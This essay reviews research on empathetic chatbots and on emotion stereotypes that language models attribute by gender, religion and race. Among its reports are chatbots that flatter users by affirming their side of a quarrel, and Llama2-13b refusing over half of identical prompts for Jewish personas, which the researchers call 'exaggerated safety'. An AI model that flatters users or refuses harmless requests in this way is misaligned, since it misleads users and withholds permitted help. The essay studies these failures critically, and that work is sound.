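A ban on emotion regulation also leaves open what a chatbot should say instead. Suppose you tell it about the colleague your boss would not promote, and it ignores your anger and lists the steps of a complaints procedure. You may calm down because you have a plan, or get angrier because nobody seems to care. In *SENSE-7*, a 2025 study of how users perceive empathy in long conversations with AI, one participant rated an agent's reply "Very poor" because it was "jumping to solutions right away". Another found it helpful when the agent acknowledged their feelings first. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in the preprint of the sycophancy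 study that if a user explains what they think and asks what to do, a chatbot that offers suggestions without questioning the user's view implicitly affirms it.

Curry and Cercas Curry could answer that they object to systems whose purpose is to manage emotions, not to every reply that affects one. This answer is difficult to reconcile with their limitations section, where they also want developers to prevent ChatGPT from validating emotions by accident. A more workable rule might be that a chatbot may acknowledge an emotion and ask about its cause, but should not take a side before it has good grounds. That would still affect people's emotions, but it would leave more of the judging to them.

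### Who knows enough, and who is responsible?

The demand for knowledge of a person's character would also rule out much ordinary kindness. A helpline volunteer does not know whether the caller is timid or arrogant, and a stranger on a train cannot check whether your nephew cheated, but we don't usually conclude that they should avoid comforting anybody. Chatbots do have a particular weakness here, because they often hear only one side of a quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely than the non-flattering one to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

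Curry and Cercas Curry can reply that the volunteer is responsible for what she says and the chatbot is not. This is true, but the company that trains and sells the chatbot can be responsible for what it says. A sad song also affects people's moods without understanding them, and nobody holds the song responsible. Unlike a song, though, a chatbot seems to have listened to the person first. Curry and Cercas Curry say that a chatbot's performed empathy gives "a false sense of validity or importance", and this seems a better objection than the lack of anyone to blame.

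People may value a chatbot's empathy less than a person's and still let its flattery affect their judgement. They think less of empathetic replies that they believe AI has edited. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), a short article in a cognitive science journal, links this to what human empathy normally tells them. Someone who empathises with you is likely to be close to you and to stand by you later, but an automated reply is no sign of either. Yet when Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, the label made no significant difference to the reply's effect on their judgement.

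### The exception for therapy and education

In their limitations section, Curry and Cercas Curry concede that validating emotions may be helpful in some uses, such as psychotherapy or educational chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with "no place". Earlier in the paper they say that the argument applies to any use of empathetic AI, and one of their two examples is a conversational agent for mental health. Therapy is also where a misjudged reply could do the most harm. If the benefits can outweigh the lack of understanding there, they might do so elsewhere too, depending on how large they are.

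One could defend the exception by specifying what each use requires. Schaich Borg and Read argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different applications need different combinations of the abilities associated with empathy. A maths tutor that detects frustration and offers an easier problem needs very little information about a pupil's character, while a chatbot that helps someone decide whether to leave a marriage needs much more. This defence is difficult because people bring both kinds of problem to the same general-purpose chatbot.

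The evidence of benefit is mixed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish at several institutions. The analysis included everyone in the trial, however little they used the app. Emotional well-being, belonging and closeness to the university all improved in the app group, while the latter two stayed roughly flat in the control group. The emotional gains seem to have come mainly from more positive feelings, a real benefit that does not obviously depend on soothing anger or grief. But the trial tested the whole app, so the gains cannot be credited to empathetic replies alone.

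The University of British Columbia (UBC) reported a second trial, with less favorable results for the chatbot, in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" that the researchers designed to be ideally supportive, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

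## Emotion labels and stereotypes in language models

A chatbot that responds to feelings must first name them, usually from a short list. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues examined where these lists come from in their survey of emotion analysis. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, for work from 2014 to 2022 with phrases such as "emotion detection" or "emotion classification" in the title or abstract. After removing duplicates and competition entries, they had 438 papers. They kept the 154 that had more citations than the median, though the most recent papers needed only one citation.

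Most of these papers sort emotions into separate categories, and the most popular set is the psychologist Paul Ekman's: anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise. The second most popular, Plutchik's, adds trust and anticipation. The citation rule may exaggerate the popularity of Ekman's set a little, since a paper with an unusual list probably gets fewer citations, but most of the widely used datasets follow it too.

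The survey identifies four gaps in the field. First, the emotion categories often don't suit the application. Guilt and loneliness are both labelled as sadness, though a mental health tool would need to tell them apart. Ekman wanted to know which emotions are basic, not which ones are useful to software. Second, the terminology is loose, and "prediction" and "classification" often mean the same thing. Third, researchers borrow their theories from psychology and ignore philosophers, who object that Ekman neglects what emotions are about. Fourth, researchers rarely record who wrote or labelled their data, although a man of 60 and a man of 20 may read different emotions into the same sentence.

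To close this last gap, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues want datasets to record people's age, gender, ethnicity and culture, and suggest giving models this information too. The suggestion looks riskier in light of how language models respond when told a person's gender.

### Angry men and sad women

Emotion attribution is the task of naming the emotion a given person would feel in a described event. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) used this task to look for emotion stereotypes in language models, meaning socially shared generalisations about what members of a group feel. Their persona prompts told the models to answer as "a man" or "a woman".

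The researchers used 7,586 events from ISEAR, an international survey in which about 3,000 people described situations where they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness and shame. In early 2024, five models (GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2) named an emotion for each event, both as a man and as a woman, with three wordings of the persona prompt. After the researchers dropped answers of more than one word, 212,936 remained, containing 471 different emotion words.

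| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The gap varied a lot between models. Llama2-70b attributed anger to men about five times as often as to women (3,270 against 645), while Mistral-7b did so only slightly more often (3,109 against 2,608). The researchers write that the direction of the trend is the same in every model, which is true of the six emotions in the table but not of shame, which Llama2-7b attributed more often to women and Llama2-70b more often to men.

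The researchers interpret the move from anger to sadness as a loss of agency. An angry person thinks she deserves better and wants to do something about it, whereas a sad person sees herself as helpless. This interpretation is close to Curry's account of anger, and it recalls the Greek texts in which women have no legitimate anger. Disappointment does not fit the pattern, because the researchers also count it as a sign of agency, yet the models attributed it to women more often than to men.

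One of the events was "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." The woman who reported it had felt anger. Llama2-7b, answering as a woman, chose sadness and wrote about loss and distance in the relationship. Answering as a man, it chose anger, the emotion the woman had reported, and wrote that the man's natural instinct would be to defend himself.

### Do the errors come from stereotypes?

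The models might have learned a real difference between men and women. To check, the researchers limited Llama2-13b to ISEAR's seven emotions and compared its answers with the emotions people had reported. They measured precision and recall. For anger, precision is the share of the model's "anger" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of events people had reported as anger that the model also labelled as anger.

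For men, the model found nearly all of the anger (recall 0.93), but about half of its anger labels were wrong (precision 0.51). For women, its anger labels were usually right (precision 0.81), but it missed about half of the cases (recall 0.49). It overused the sadness label for women, catching 98% of their sad events, but fewer than half of those labels were correct.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the attributions reflect stereotypes and not lived experience. Missing half of women's anger is a serious mistake whatever the reason. But people surveyed for ISEAR were asked for an event for each emotion, so the dataset contains about 1,095 events for each of the seven and can't be used to measure how often men and women feel them. If women really were sad more often in daily life, a model that had learned this correctly could still give too many sadness labels on a survey that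 fixed the number of sad events in advance. Stereotypes are the most likely explanation because the errors match what psychologists know about people's beliefs about gender, but an exaggerated version of some real difference would produce similar errors.

The persona prompt also complicates the results. One version includes the instruction to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity" but gives no information about the person except a gender. This encourages the model to generalise and probably exaggerates the stereotypes in its answers. The experiment shows that the associations exist and are easy to bring out, but it is weaker evidence about a system that labels an email without any information about who wrote it.

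The comparison with real reports also covered only one model, from the family with the largest gender gaps. GPT-4 and Mistral-7b might have made fewer such errors.

*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with four other models and added nationality. When the prompts specified a gender as well as a country, the models attributed more anger and shame to men and more sadness and fear to women. Accuracy on anger also rose for men from some countries. For Malawi, it went from 0.66 with the country alone to 0.78 for men. This rise does not necessarily show that the models recognised men's anger better. Accuracy on a single emotion normally means recall, and a model can raise its recall for men's anger by answering "anger" more often when the prompt specifies a man.

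### Compassionate Buddhists and missing answers

Religion is a harder case, because religions openly teach their followers which emotions to cultivate. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) used the same ISEAR events with seven models and 19 personas. One persona was non-religious, and the other 18 were devout, practising or cultural Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus. With three wordings, this produced just over three million answers.

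Some models often declined to answer. Llama2-13b refused 55.61% of the prompts for Jewish personas and 31.75% of those for Muslim ones, but hardly any for non-religious ones, although the events were identical. The researchers call this "exaggerated safety" and link it to NLP research mostly discussing Judaism and Islam in the context of hate speech. If so, training meant to protect these groups made the model treat them as a dangerous topic. The problem was already fading in 2024. Llama3-70b refused almost no prompts, and GPT-4o refused none.

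All seven models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists. Llama2-7b did so in more than half of its answers for a cultural Buddhist, for events that included insults, exams and quarrels. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered with *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, which isn't an emotion, while the Llama 3 models often answered with *krodha*, or wrath. Llama3-8b's most common answer for Jews was *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining.

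The researchers ask whether such answers are stereotypes or educated guesses. Compassion is a central Buddhist virtue, so mentioning it reflects some accurate information about Buddhism. But love, joy and equanimity are equally important in the same teaching, and the models seldom mentioned them, except for Llama2-13b, which often chose equanimity. The jump from non-violence to wrath is better evidence of typecasting, since no single understanding of Hinduism would support both.

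A religion's teachings about emotion also differ from what its followers feel. A devout Buddhist betrayed by a friend may be furious even though he thinks he ought not to be. ISEAR records respondents' religion, so the researchers could have compared the models' answers with believers' own reports, as they did for gender. Instead they compared the personas with one another and with religious teaching.

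### Whose anger counts?

For their study of race, Kamruzzaman and colleagues used four models that accept both images and text: Gemma3-12B, LLaVA-13B, Llama3.2-Vision-11B and MiniCPM-V-8B. They took 2,100 ISEAR events, 300 for each emotion, and 400 photographs of neutral faces. The faces were of Asian, Black, Latin and White people, with 50 men and 50 women in each group. The researchers identified the person to the model with a written label such as "Asian female", a face, or both. They asked the model what this person would feel, and did not ask it to play the person.

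The written labels had the largest effect. With text alone, the models attributed anger to Black people about 34,300 times and to Asian people about 24,600 times. They attributed shame most often to Asian people, and guilt more often to White people than to Latin people. Faces alone produced smaller differences, though the models still attributed anger most often to Black people.

When the researchers asked the models to identify the race of the people in the photographs, the models chose the pictured person's category 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Kamruzzaman and colleagues infer that the models can recognise race but mostly don't use it unless a label mentions it. This is plausible, although a model that misreads nearly a quarter of the faces would show somewhat weaker differences by race in any case.

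Among Black faces, the models attributed the most anger to those with the darkest skin and less as the skin got lighter, for both men and women. This comparison used only 16 faces per shade for each gender, so other features of those faces may have contributed. The models' choices also differed by race among Asian, Latin and White faces of the same shade. They attributed anger most often to Latin people, fear to White people and shame to Asian people.

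Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue in their discussion that people accept anger only from those whose social standing seems to entitle them to it. They contrast Serena Williams, whose outburst at the 2018 US Open drew heavy criticism, with John McEnroe, whose tantrums people found entertaining. They say people see Black people's anger as a threat and assume Asian people don't get angry at all, which makes Asian people's needs easier to ignore. Shame fits this pattern too, because it concerns the kind of person you are rather than, like guilt, something you did.

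So the same label can count as a privilege or an insult. In the gender study, anger gave men agency and self-respect, while in the race study it makes Black people seem dangerous. Both interpretations may be right, but the counts can't establish either without evidence of what the anger is supposed to be about. LLaVA-13B attributed one Black man's anger to the injustices and small slights he faces every day. Kamruzzaman and colleagues say this reinforces a stereotype of aggression, but they later credit the models with correctly identifying such slights as a cause of Black people's anger. On Curry's view that anger can be a fitting response to a wrong, the explanation is at least partly respectful, though it is still a guess based only on the man's race and gender.

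### Should a model take account of who you are?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues think a fair model should give the same answer regardless of a person's race, skin tone or gender, unless these are relevant to the event. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the survey that models should receive demographic information. Curry, Amanda Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco worked on both papers. In the survey, they wrote that factors such as gender can significantly shape how people experience emotions. In 2025, they and Kamruzzaman wrote that race and gender, unlike religion and culture, do not determine a person's "emotional landscape".

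Separating two uses of the information resolves part of the conflict. Knowing who labelled a sentence helps researchers see whose interpretation the system is learning. Telling the system that the writer is a woman so that it can adjust its prediction is much closer to a persona prompt.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the first use in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. They tested emotion software on tweets from Los Angeles, some in General American English and some with many features of African American Vernacular English. They relied on African American annotators who speak the dialect to judge the second group, since they may recognise "You're a fool", for instance, as banter and not an insult. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly labelled as angry 25% of the General American tweets that contained no anger, and 60% of the African American tweets that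 contained none.

SpanEmo was not given the writers' race, so a rule against using racial labels would not have helped. The software needed more information about how a particular community talks. Only three annotators came from that community, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

The harder cases depend on what counts as "relevant". If a stranger follows someone home at night, it may be reasonable to expect more fear from a woman than from a man. Kamruzzaman and colleagues say that the content of the event should justify any difference, but they don't explain how to decide when it does. A cautious designer could let the model ask the person how they feel, which is usually possible in a chat.

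### Later tests and attempted repairs

Other teams have found related patterns. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), a study of romantic AI companions, reports that models playing men chose anger more often than models playing women or personas without a gender. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), most of the image-and-text models used more emotion words for female characters, but Gemini used more for male ones.

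Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They gave six models 1,000 written descriptions of photographs and asked which of 26 emotions the person in each one felt, then swapped the person's gender and asked again. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference for any emotion. The other three differed on one or two, such as pleasure or anticipation, and none of the six differed significantly on anger or sadness.

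Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a significant gender bias for at least one emotion. They found one in only three of the six models, and even that number seems too high, because they ran about 155 tests and got four significant results, when chance alone would normally produce about eight.

It is too early to say that the problem has gone away. The photographs rarely seem to show angry people. When Herbert and colleagues later ran two specially trained models on the same 1,000 scenes without mentioning gender, each found anger in only about 20, so the test can hardly show whether models attribute anger more to one gender. The researchers also compared only totals, so changes in opposite directions on different scenes would cancel out. The result may also depend on the question, since they asked about another person and did not ask the model to play a role. But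 Kamruzzaman and colleagues also asked about other people, and their models still attributed more anger to men. The newest model in any of these studies, GPT-5-mini, is a small model from 2025, so we can infer little from these results about the larger models of late 2026.

Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove bias from a version of Mistral-7b. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not help. Adding two examples to the prompt, in which a man and a woman felt the same emotions, increased the number of emotions with significant differences from one to five. Further training on pairs of descriptions that differed only in gender seemed to work.

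In the workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, Herbert and colleagues note that the retrained models never predicted anger. By their counts, these models also gave about 20 of the 26 possible labels per description. A model that answers with nearly every emotion will treat men and women alike, but it won't be much use. In the other version of the paper, which used different training settings, the model gave fewer than six labels per description and predicted anger again, and there was still no significant difference between the genders. That is a better result, but the original model had differed by gender on only one emotion, so there was little bias to remove.
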